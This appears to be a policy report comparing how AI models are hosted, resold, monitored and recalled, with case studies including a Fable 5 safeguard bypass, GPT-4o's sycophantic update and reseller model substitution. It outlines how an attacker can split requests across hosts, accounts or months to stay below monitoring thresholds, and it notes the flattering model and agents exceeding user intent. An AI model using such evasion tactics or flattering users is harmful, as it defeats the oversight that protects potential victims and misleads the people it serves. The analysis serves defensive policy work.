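Users may not realise how many companies are involved. When GitHub, which Microsoft owns, added Fable 5 to its Copilot coding assistant, it explained that this model, unlike the other Claude models in Copilot, required data retention for Anthropic's safety checks (GitHub, 2026). A programmer who had dealt only with GitHub now had to consider Anthropic's rules too.

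### Forty requests and four hosts

Suppose an attacker needs forty answers to plan a break-in at a water company's control system. An engineering student might ask any one of the questions. Four companies host the same model, and each investigates when a customer has sent fifteen requests on related subjects.

The attacker sends ten requests to each host. No host investigates, because the threshold is fifteen. Someone with all four hosts' records would count fifteen requests before the attacker had sent half of the 40. The attacker could have sent fourteen requests to each host, 56 in total, without triggering an investigation.

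If the developer served every customer itself, it would see all the requests to its model together from the start. This is the best monitoring argument for integration, but it has limits. The attacker could use four developers' models instead of four hosts for one model, and then no developer would see more than ten requests. Or the attacker could open four accounts with one developer, which would have to work out that they belonged to the same person. The attacker could also spread the requests over time. If a developer deletes its records after 30 days and the attacker sends ten requests a month for four months, the developer never has many more than ten on file.

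Linking related requests also depends on which ones the host keeps. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only requests that a filter has flagged. If each of the forty questions looks innocent, the filter flags none of them, and AWS has nothing to link. For Fable 5.1, AWS keeps everything, which would preserve the evidence.

Pooling records from the four companies that host the model puts all their customers' private data in one place, where a thief could get it in a single break-in. It also produces more false alarms. A security consultant who sends five harmless questions to each host would have twenty in the pool. Suppose the hosts have 100,000 customers between them, including ten attackers and 1,000 honest people whose ordinary questions reach the limit of fifteen. Investigators would open 1,010 cases to find the ten attackers. Raising the limit to thirty might leave only 50 honest people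 under suspicion and would still catch anyone who sent forty requests, but an attacker who guessed the new limit could stop at 29.

Each host could share only a count of suspicious requests per customer and keep the prompts to itself. An investigator who saw a count of forty would have to go back to the hosts to find out whether the customer was the consultant or the attacker. This is slower, but it exposes the content of only a few accounts instead of all 100,000.

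### The 30-day rule for Fable 5

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026, with the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Members of the public saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected businesses that had arranged zero data retention, often because their lawyers or regulators insisted on it.

Anthropic promised to delete the data after 30 days, except for conversations that its systems had flagged or that the law required it to keep. Babu reported for Reuters that the company could keep flagged material for up to two years.

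The rule caused the most trouble on Amazon Bedrock, where customers had to turn on the data-sharing setting before they could use the models. AWS warned in its launch announcement that their data would then leave its "data and security boundary", but Anthropic said on its help page that data from Bedrock would stay in AWS. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, a critique from a security research firm, suggests that both could be true if AWS stored the data and Anthropic's reviewers read it there. But neither company had given customers a clear answer in writing, which a bank would need before approving the models.

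The launch also made it harder for some customers to monitor their own staff. Securosis points out that anyone with the right key could turn on sharing for a whole account with one command. The command appeared in a log that many companies' security tools weren't set up to check. AWS had prepared a way for companies to block the setting but published the instructions only after the launch.

Regulated customers objected to the data-sharing rule. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a German user who called it a "deal breaker". Another user worked with American health data, which companies can legally share only with suppliers that have signed a special agreement. The user's company had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. Critics also worried that the US government could use the CLOUD Act to demand European customers' data from Anthropic.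 This objection is weaker than the others because AWS is also an American company and was already subject to that law.

Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to a report in The Verge that Babu relays. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Tells Employees to Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* notes that Microsoft was selling the same model to business customers at the time. The two actions were consistent, since each buyer could decide for itself about its own secrets. Microsoft's restriction suggests that the objections weren't confined to small firms that had misunderstood the rule.

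The rule had been in effect for three days when a US export-control order interrupted access to both models. The argument over retention continued through the summer. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September.

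Anthropic had started work before OpenAI's announcement, though the announcement may have added to the pressure. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits talks with more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the whole financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group for large banks' security chiefs had spent months on the design.

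By the autumn, AWS had also replaced the sharing setting with one that lets its own staff review flagged conversations. The old setting still exists, but AWS describes sharing data with developers as "not supported today". Anthropic could therefore no longer see Bedrock customers' conversations, even where the 30-day rule still applied, though AWS could still search them.

### Who does the watching now

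Under the original rule, Anthropic handled the storage, the automated detection and the review of flagged conversations for businesses that bought Fable 5 from it. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets different companies do these jobs.

| Arrangement | Who stores the data | Who runs the detection | Who reviews what it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule, bought from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
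| 30-day rule on Bedrock, as AWS now applies it | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, bought from Anthropic | Customer | Anthropic | Customer |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock or Google Cloud | Customer | Cloud company | Customer |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Customer, or OpenAI with the customer holding the keys | OpenAI | Customer, while OpenAI sees the type of alert and its severity |

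In Anthropic's system, the customer keeps its conversations in its own cloud storage and encrypts them with its own keys. Software searches recent traffic for signs of stolen accounts and of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When it finds any, it writes a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team collects the report and looks up the conversation in its own records. Anthropic and the cloud companies call this zero data retention because they keep no copies, although the customer now stores the conversations.

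A bank can arguably monitor its own use of a model better than Anthropic could alone. The bank's staff know whether an employee had a reason to ask about a flaw in the payment system, while someone at Anthropic would have to guess. The bank also wants to find thieves and runaway software agents, because it would be their first victim.

Reporting misuse to a customer's security team achieves nothing if the customer is itself the wrongdoer, for example if its managers have told the model to break into a competitor's network. Anthropic limits the scheme to eligible organisations, which should keep out most fronts for criminals. Its live filters still check every request, and it reserves the right to withdraw the arrangement from a customer that misuses it. But its announcement describes reports going straight to the customer and doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic. OpenAI's design is stronger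 here because OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can share the conversation if it wants to appeal.

Anthropic also gives up the chance to learn from conversations its staff can't read. Pogorelec notes that the system can catch an AI agent going beyond its user's intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database. A developer would want to study that conversation before training its next model, but under the new design Anthropic depends on the customer to send it.

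The system also seems less likely to catch the attacker with forty requests. Separate stores under separate keys protect privacy but make it harder to link one company's traffic to another's. Amazon runs the detection on Bedrock and Google, its competitor, runs it on Google Cloud, so neither sees what happens on the other's service.

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that the system had entered public beta, meaning customers can use it while the company is still testing it. It works on Anthropic's own platform, on the version of that platform sold through AWS, on Bedrock and on Google Cloud, but not yet on Microsoft's Foundry.

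Eligible customers are still temporarily exempt from the 30-day rule, and AWS says the exemption will end on Bedrock on 31 December 2026. Anthropic argued in June that checking requests one at a time misses the most sophisticated attacks. It has therefore accepted a gap that it had earlier called too risky, for some of its largest customers and for up to four months. Perhaps it judged that banks were unlikely to be the source of an attack, or perhaps it couldn't do without their business.

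### When the customer's account is stolen

An attack can come through the account of a customer, such as a bank, without the customer knowing. In early 2025, Microsoft took legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleged that members had used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others, who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

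Vetting customers doesn't prevent a thief from using a genuine customer's account. Such theft is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour, which is partly why Anthropic wanted to store data.

Intermediaries make abnormal behaviour harder to recognise because they divide the evidence among several companies. Suppose a thief steals a law firm's key and uses it to write malicious code through a cloud company. The cloud company can see that the account has become ten times busier and that the requests come from a new country. The law firm knows that none of its staff writes code, but it may not check its records until the bill arrives. The developer knows best what an attempt to get round its filters looks like, but on Bedrock it doesn't receive the prompts. A developer that sold directly to the law firm would have both its own knowledge and the cloud company's, but it would still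 need the firm to confirm that the requests weren't its own.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends its warning to the company that can answer that question and cancel the stolen key. It works less well against a thief who has taken over the customer's whole cloud account rather than one key. Such a thief might be able to delete the stored conversations or intercept the warning, but would not be able to reach records held at Anthropic or AWS.

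### Checking what a host is really running

Resellers can hide things from users as well as from the developer. A company that advertises GPT-5 could send requests to a cheaper model and keep the difference. It could also run the right model with hidden instructions not to refuse requests. In either case, the developer's safety tests would be weak evidence of how safe the user's version was.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether a host is running the same model in the same way as a genuine copy. An auditor sends the same prompts many times to both. If the two match, the host's replies should differ from the genuine ones no more than two batches of genuine replies differ from each other. The researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave detectably different replies.

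A host's replies can differ without any cheating, because it may have compressed the weights to save memory or added instructions of its own. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran genuine models with extra instructions of the kind hosts add. The earlier test wrongly rejected them 67% of the time, so some of the 11 services may have been running the right model.

Wang and colleagues' own test gives the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one it picks. Models have stable preferences, and extra instructions rarely change them. With 20 such choices, each repeated 50 times, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and wrongly rejected only 7% of genuine models that had been given extra instructions. This tolerance of extra instructions is also a drawback for safety, because a host that ran the right model but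 told it not to refuse requests would probably pass.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) set a harder standard by requiring that a test still work when the host tries to defeat it. A dishonest host could learn to recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model.

The worst results so far come from unofficial resellers, which sell access to models in countries where the developers don't offer it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of them and 187 academic papers that had used them. The researchers then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. Of these 24 services, 11 failed an identity check and three more gave replies unusually far from the official ones. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model.

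Errors in the check can't explain a failure rate that high. When Zhang and colleagues tested the check on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones about 3% of the time. At that rate, there would be fewer than one false positive in 24.

However, a model could pass the check and still perform differently from the original. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its expected identity at all three resellers, yet it scored about 37% on medical exam questions there, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. The resellers' versions also gave less harmful answers when attacked. With one technique for getting round refusals, the harmfulness score was about 0.67 through the resellers, compared with 0.90 through Google, so a researcher who tested Gemini through one of these resellers would have concluded that it was safer than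 it is.

A reseller connects with its own credentials, so the developer sees one account and none of the reseller's customers. Fifteen of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied were run by people who gave no clear identity, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. These figures don't apply to AWS or Google Cloud, which have contracts with the developers and reputations to lose.

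Testing has become cheap enough for anyone to do regularly. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model to pick a letter, number or colour, because models differ in which answers they pick most often. An audit takes 250 requests and cost less than five US cents for each of the four models priced. It can't distinguish a substituted model from changed settings, so a failed test is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove substitution. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adds that an average can hide occasional bad runs, and recommends measuring the worst cases separately, especially for agents that work on long tasks.

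### Does integration improve monitoring?

All of these tests need a genuine copy of the model for comparison. An auditor can run one if the weights are open, but has to rely on the developer's own service if the model is closed. For closed models, the tests can therefore expose a dishonest reseller but not a developer that has quietly changed its own model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes this problem in the services that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell directly, where customers can't see which model runs or how. It proposes that developers supply proofs of what they ran, which an auditor could check without learning confidential details of the model.

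Licensing gives outsiders a partial substitute for such proofs. Anyone can compare Fable 5.2 on Bedrock with Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's platform. If the two differed, customers couldn't tell which company had changed something, but they would have a reason to ask both. A reseller also has engineers who study the model for their own reasons, and Amazon discovered a weakness in Fable 5. If Anthropic offered the model only in its own apps, outsiders would have no second service to compare, and fewer experts would have a reason to study the model. Outsiders can't test a model that the developer never releases.

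Vertical integration gives the developer a better view of its users. The developer sees every prompt, knows who pays and can connect accounts that a cloud company would keep apart. But it also decides what everyone else learns about how the model is used, as xAI could with the images people made in Grok's private app.

A developer can get much of the benefit without owning the product, if its contracts require someone competent to keep and search the records. AWS does this for the Fable models under the 30-day rule, though it didn't build them and doesn't send Anthropic the conversations. Connecting AWS's records with Google's by contract is much harder, because the two companies compete for the same customers and have promised them that their data won't be moved. An attacker who splits the work between AWS and Google therefore still has a good chance of going unnoticed.

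## How fast a fault can be corrected or a model withdrawn

To correct a fault in its model, or block a way to misuse it, a company has to find the problem, make a fix, and get the fix to every copy of the model in use. If no fix is ready, the company can recall the model, which means withdrawing it, or one version of it, from the people who already use it.

A developer can change the instructions or filters around a model it hosts, and every user gets the change at once. A fault in the weights, such as a tendency to deceive users, may need retraining. That takes longer, and customers benefit only when they switch to the new version.

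| Arrangement | Finding the fault | Making the fix | Getting it to every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Slow, because only staff use the model | Developer | Almost immediate |
| Developer's own products | Many users, but few outside experts | Developer | Hours or days |
| API | Deployers test the model too | Developer for the model, deployer for its app | Fast for filters, slow for new weights if deployers delay switching |
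| Resale through a cloud company | Cloud company's engineers test it too, but the developer may not see prompts | Mostly the developer | Cloud company must act as well, and may keep old versions longer |
| Licensed copy | Licensee sees the problems and must report them | Licensee may have to adapt the developer's fix to its altered copy | Licensee decides when to install it |
| Open weights | Anyone can study the model | Anyone can make one | Some copies never get it |

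Licensing therefore tends to shorten the search for faults, because more people with different interests are looking, and to lengthen the delivery of fixes.

### How much the slowest users matter

Suppose a developer finishes a fix today. It reaches 60% of the model's use after 1 day, 30% after 7 days and the last 10% after 90 days. The 60% might be the developer's own app and customers who accept updates automatically. The 30% might be companies that test every change for a week, and the 10% companies that run a licensed copy or refuse to leave an old version. The average exposure to the fault is

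0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 90 = 0.6 + 2.1 + 9 = 11.7 days

The slowest tenth accounts for 9 of the 11.7 days. The developer would save 6 days by persuading the slowest tenth to update within 30 days, but only 0.6 days by making its fastest updates instant.

The average is a fair measure for ordinary mistakes, such as bad advice about medicines, because the harm rises with use. But it understates the danger from deliberate misuse, because an attacker who knows about the fault will look for a copy that still has it, and for that attacker the fault lasts 90 days.

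These figures also leave out the time it takes to find the fault. Suppose a vertically integrated developer can update everyone in 1 day but takes 20 days to notice a problem, because nobody outside the company studies the model closely. Suppose also that a developer that licenses its model hears about the same problem from a customer after 5 days, and its fix takes an average of 11.7 days to reach users. Excluding the time needed to make the fix, which we assume is the same for both, the integrated developer's users are exposed for 21 days and the licensor's for 16.7. Integration would shorten exposure only if the integrated developer found the fault in less than 15.7 days.

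### Why customers stay on old versions

Many business customers use version pinning, which means they choose an exact version of a model and keep it until they decide to change. For example, a pharmacy chain might have checked its app's answers to 2,000 questions about medicines. It would have to repeat those checks for a newer model, which could phrase its answers differently, refuse different questions or produce text the app can't process.

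OpenAI advises customers who plan to switch models to first run typical requests through both and compare the results. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that a company's promises to its customers or the rules of its industry may require a new review when it changes models.

Microsoft, which sells many developers' models through its Foundry service, keeps a model's weights fixed after general release. Customers on its standard plans can turn off automatic upgrades. Their app keeps using the old model until the retirement date, when that model stops working.

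Retirement dates limit how long a faulty old version can stay in use, and a reseller's dates can be much later than the developer's. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires, but its dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives at least six months' notice for models added to Bedrock before 7 September 2026.

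| Model | Retirement on Anthropic's own platform | Retirement on Amazon Bedrock | Extra time on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 | 5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 | Just over 4 months |

Anthropic switched off Sonnet 4.5 on its own platform at the end of November, but companies already using it on Bedrock can continue until April. Anthropic can raise the Bedrock price for the last few months, which encourages those companies to leave earlier. For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months for most models and 45 days for the rest.

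OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down its main models and at least three months' for specialised variants, but it announced the January 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o only three months ahead. Microsoft normally retires a model 18 months after its general release and grants no extensions.

An old model isn't necessarily unsafe, and pinning a version protects a customer from any new fault that comes with an upgrade. Long notice periods become a problem when the weights have a serious fault that only a newer version corrects. But OpenAI can shorten its notice periods for safety reasons, and Microsoft reserves the right to an emergency retirement if it finds a security problem.

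### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June 2026, and they became unavailable worldwide three days later. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had its own researchers test Fable 5's safeguards.

The researchers found a way to make the model identify security holes in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

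Accounts of the next morning differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks early on Friday in which the government tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

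The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* announced that the company would therefore disable both models for every customer.

At 9:26 p.m., AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order. Under the ordinary schedule in AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the model would have stayed on Bedrock until at least June 2027, and customers would have had six months' warning.

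Anthropic could act this quickly because the models ran only on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled, so customers had no copies to delete. If Anthropic had licensed copies to 500 companies, it would have had to contact all 500 and trust each of them to stop using the models. It could not have recalled the weights at all if it had published them.

Customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available, but the speed left them no time to test it first. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for indirect connections to the models, for example in a sales program or a coding tool, because a company's app can depend on a model the company has never heard of.

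### Was the recall justified?

Anthropic called the weakness narrow and objected to recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Its later tests support that view. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

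Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but an outside expert, Luta Security chief executive Katie Moussouris, read Amazon's report and agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

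On this evidence, the weakness added little to what an attacker could already do. The government had less evidence when it acted, and Anthropic had said that the underlying model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. But the order also covered Mythos 5, which had gone only to a few vetted partners, and it did not specify a fault for Anthropic to correct. A centrally hosted model can be withdrawn just as quickly when the recall is a mistake.

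Anthropic then trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of attempts. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Because it works outside the model's weights, Anthropic could add it to Fable 5 without asking customers to move to a new version.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, starting with its own apps and platform, and promised to restore the cloud services as quickly as possible (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

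The cloud companies seem to have added little delay to Fable 5's return. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a Japanese reseller's test on 1 July, when the model already worked through one American connection but failed through others. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model returned to the three big clouds soon after it returned to Anthropic's own services.

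The models were away for nearly three weeks, but much of that time went on talks between Anthropic and the government, so the case doesn't show how long the filter took to build. It does show that companies can lose time arguing about whether a fault is serious. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each method of getting round a model's safeguards on four questions:

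- How much does it let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first question. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start limiting the damage as soon as it confirms the severity. The scores would be more useful if the government also accepted them, since it ordered the recall in June.

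Amazon's discovery of the weakness is evidence in favour of licensing. It came within about two days of the launch, after Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which it introduced partly to study such techniques, is not reported to have helped. But Amazon has its own security researchers and a large stake in Anthropic. A small app maker would be much less likely to find such a weakness or to get a warning to a cabinet secretary.

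### OpenAI's over-flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI corrected a fault in ChatGPT, a product it controlled from end to end. Its update to GPT-4o, the model behind the app, had made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This could harm someone in a mental health crisis.

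The update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

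OpenAI went from first release to full reversal in about five days. It owned the app, saw the complaints directly, still had the old version to go back to, and didn't need another company's agreement.

However, the fault had passed OpenAI's own review. The update combined several changes that had looked good separately. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a training signal, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

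An independent deployer might have noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update before its customers did. It might also have been pleased by the high ratings, as OpenAI was, so licensing would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. But licensing did let businesses avoid the update. A business that had pinned a dated version of GPT-4o through the API kept the behaviour it had tested, while ChatGPT users got the new version whether they wanted it or not.

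### Security updates on phones

Neither recall required many separate companies to cooperate. Updates for Android phones do, and researchers have measured how long they take. Google writes the Android operating system, other manufacturers adapt it to their phones, and mobile carriers often test an update before their customers get it. Apple writes its own system, makes the phones and sends updates directly to their owners.

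In the United States, between August 2015 and December 2019, Android manufacturers and carriers took a median of 24 days to begin sending out a security update. Phones then took a median of 11 more days to install it. Apple doesn't have to wait for a separate manufacturer and carrier, but it still has to test its updates, and owners still have to install them.

Part of the delay comes from the number of different phones. One manufacturer sold so many combinations of model, country and carrier that each round of updates required about 20,000 variations. *50 Shades of Support*, a study of 599 devices from four manufacturers, found that practices particular to each manufacturer also contributed to the delay. Google's own Pixel phones received their monthly updates without delay. Google writes Android and designs the Pixel, so this is some evidence for integration, although Google also has far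 fewer models to maintain than its largest licensees.

The newest study, *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates*, covers 567,000 update records from 2014 to 2024 for 904 devices from six manufacturers in 98 countries. It finds that update timing differs notably between manufacturers, device types and regions. Differences between licensees have therefore persisted after a decade, though the study covers only Android and doesn't measure Apple's advantage.

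Direct comparisons with Apple are scarce and old. In 2016, SecurityWeek reported that Google took 96 days to release a patch for one well-known flaw after the chip company Qualcomm notified it, while Apple fixed a different set of flaws in 10 days. Two cases can't establish a general difference, and the flaws may not have been equally hard to fix. The 96 days also cover only the time before phone manufacturers and carriers received Google's patch.

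Google has often been slow to pass on its suppliers' fixes. On average, its patches for flaws in Qualcomm's components and in Linux, the free software on which Android is built, came more than 300 days after the suppliers' own. Delay can build up wherever one company depends on another, including at the company that controls the final product.

Delivering a fix quickly is also of limited use if the fix is incomplete. In 2022 Google reported that half of the previously unknown flaws attackers had been using were variations on flaws that had already been patched.

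Phones are a poor guide to a model like Fable 5, which runs in a few companies' data centres and which users don't have to install, but they are a better guide to licensed copies. If Google discovered a fault in the Gemini models on which Apple based its own, Apple would have to check whether its altered versions had the same fault, adapt the fix and test it. For the two models that run on the user's device, Apple would then have to wait for people to install an update.

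### Airlines in bad weather

Contracts can set out a normal update schedule, but an emergency may require something the parties didn't foresee. U.S. airlines face this problem whenever the weather is bad. The major airlines sell tickets for short flights that smaller regional carriers operate under the major airlines' brands. The major airlines own some of these carriers, but most are independent and receive a flat fee per flight.

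When a storm forces the aviation authority to limit landings at an airport, a major airline may want to delay or cancel a small regional flight so that a more valuable flight can use its landing slot. The major airline can order the swap if it owns the regional carrier. Otherwise it must get an independent carrier to agree, under severe time pressure, to a change that costs the carrier money and mainly benefits the major airline.

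Forbes and Lederman (2010) found that airlines that owned their regional carriers had shorter delays than those using independent ones, and that the advantage was larger in bad weather. *What Does Governance Do?* (Forbes, Gil and Zanarone, 2025) looked for a separate benefit from managing crew and ground staff directly. It compared similar flights by the same airline on the same route, so that control of landing slots would not affect the result. Flights operated by the airline's own employees were delayed about seven minutes less on average than outsourced ones, and the difference again grew in bad weather.

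But they also found that outsourced flights did about as well as the airline's own when the airline and its partner had a long-term relationship that was valuable to both. Nearly all the disadvantage came from partners with less to lose. A comparison that lumps all outside partners together will therefore make integration look better than it is.

Recalling a model creates a similar conflict. The reseller loses sales and angers its customers, while much of the benefit goes to the developer or to people who might have been attacked. AWS acted on Anthropic's request within hours, as one might expect of a close partner with billions of dollars invested. It also knew that a government order had prompted the request, so the case doesn't show how quickly it would have acted without one. A small reseller with no such stake might have taken longer.

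### Updates that spread faults

A company that can update every copy of a model at once can also spread a fault to all of them. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Its software runs deep inside the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already affected 8.5 million computers. Many of them crashed each time they restarted and could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

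Some CrowdStrike customers had stayed on an older version of its program to avoid new faults. This didn't help them, because the setting applied to the program and not to the type of file that caused the crash. Version pinning for AI models has a similar gap. A pinned customer keeps the same weights, but a new filter from the developer can still change which requests get an answer. If a filter wrongly blocked questions about drug doses, it could disable, at the same time, every hospital app that used the model.

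A hosted model is easier to repair than 8.5 million crashed computers, because the developer can remove the filter or go back to the old version on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The developer can also release updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for this kind of update after the failure, and Microsoft already upgrades AI models region by region.

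Releasing fixes in stages delays the good ones, but usually not by much. If a developer gives an urgent fix to 1% of users immediately, another 9% after one hour and everyone else after seven hours, the average delay is 0.09 × 1 + 0.9 × 7, or about 6.4 hours. In the earlier example, the slowest tenth of users added 9 days.

An hour's wait will reveal a crash but may not reveal that a model flatters people or occasionally deceives them. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, and went ahead partly because those users liked it. To catch such faults, a developer has to know what to measure and wait long enough to see it. Customers who delay a routine upgrade give the developer some of that time, and they still have a working version if the new one turns out badly. They should have much less freedom to delay an update that corrects a fault attackers already know about.

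## Lessons from earlier licensed and integrated technologies

Companies had to choose between licensing and integration long before frontier models existed. Restaurant franchising and Android updates each illustrate one effect of that choice. Video recorders, personal computers, handheld computers, DVD players and telephones show others, including who ended up in control. People usually remember these cases as business contests, and a technology can win such a contest without being safer or better than its rivals.

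| Technology | What outside firms received | Who kept control | Who won the market | Safety or quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHS recorders | The right to make recorders, or finished machines to sell | JVC, which set the format | VHS, over Sony's Betamax | No notable difference in safety |
| IBM-compatible computers | Microsoft's operating system and Intel's chips | Microsoft and Intel, while IBM lost control | IBM-compatibles, over Apple's Macintosh | Faults became harder to trace to one company |
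| Handheld computers | Access to a platform, and sometimes a share of control over it | Varied | Mostly platforms that opened up but stayed coordinated | Not measured |
| DVD players | Secret keys for unlocking discs | An industry licensing body | DVD | Copy protection failed in 1999 |
| US telephones | Permission to connect approved equipment | Federal regulators, who took over from AT&T | Many manufacturers | Regulators found no demonstrated harm to the network |

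### VHS and Betamax

Sony introduced its Betamax home video recorder in 1975, and JVC followed with VHS in 1976. The two formats were similar, but a tape made for one would not play on the other. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces how Betamax fell behind during 1978. By the end of the 1980s, Sony and its partners had stopped making Betamax models.

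Sony licensed Betamax too, to Toshiba and Sanyo among others, but it had largely settled the design before it approached them. JVC courted partners early, listened to their suggestions and supplied finished machines for them to sell under their own brands. Its parent company, Matsushita, could make recorders in very large numbers and supplied them to RCA in the United States. By 1984 about 40 companies sold VHS equipment, compared with about a dozen for Betamax. As more homes had VHS machines, video shops stocked more VHS tapes, which gave new customers a reason to choose VHS.

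The alliances helped VHS more than they helped JVC. According to a teaching case from NYU Stern, JVC shared the technology so openly that it earned little on its investment, and Sony was making VHS recorders itself by 1988. An AI developer in JVC's position could have a widely used model and still have little money for safety work.

We can learn little about safety from the contest between VHS and Betamax because neither recorder was dangerous. Buyers compared price, picture and playing time. Betamax had a reputation for a slightly sharper picture, but its first tapes held only an hour, too short for most films.

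Film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax recorders to copy television programmes, and in 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It did so mainly because the recorder had substantial lawful uses, but it also noted that Sony's contact with its users had ended at the sale. A developer that hands over its weights could make a similar argument, but not one that answers every prompt on its own servers. The ruling concerned copyright, though, and a court need not reason the same way about injuries.

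JVC's success in licensing VHS is a poor guide to how licensing would spread an AI model, because tapes locked customers in. A family with fifty VHS tapes needed a VHS recorder, whereas a company can switch between Claude and Gemini using much the same English instructions, though it has to repeat its tests.

### IBM-compatible computers and the Macintosh

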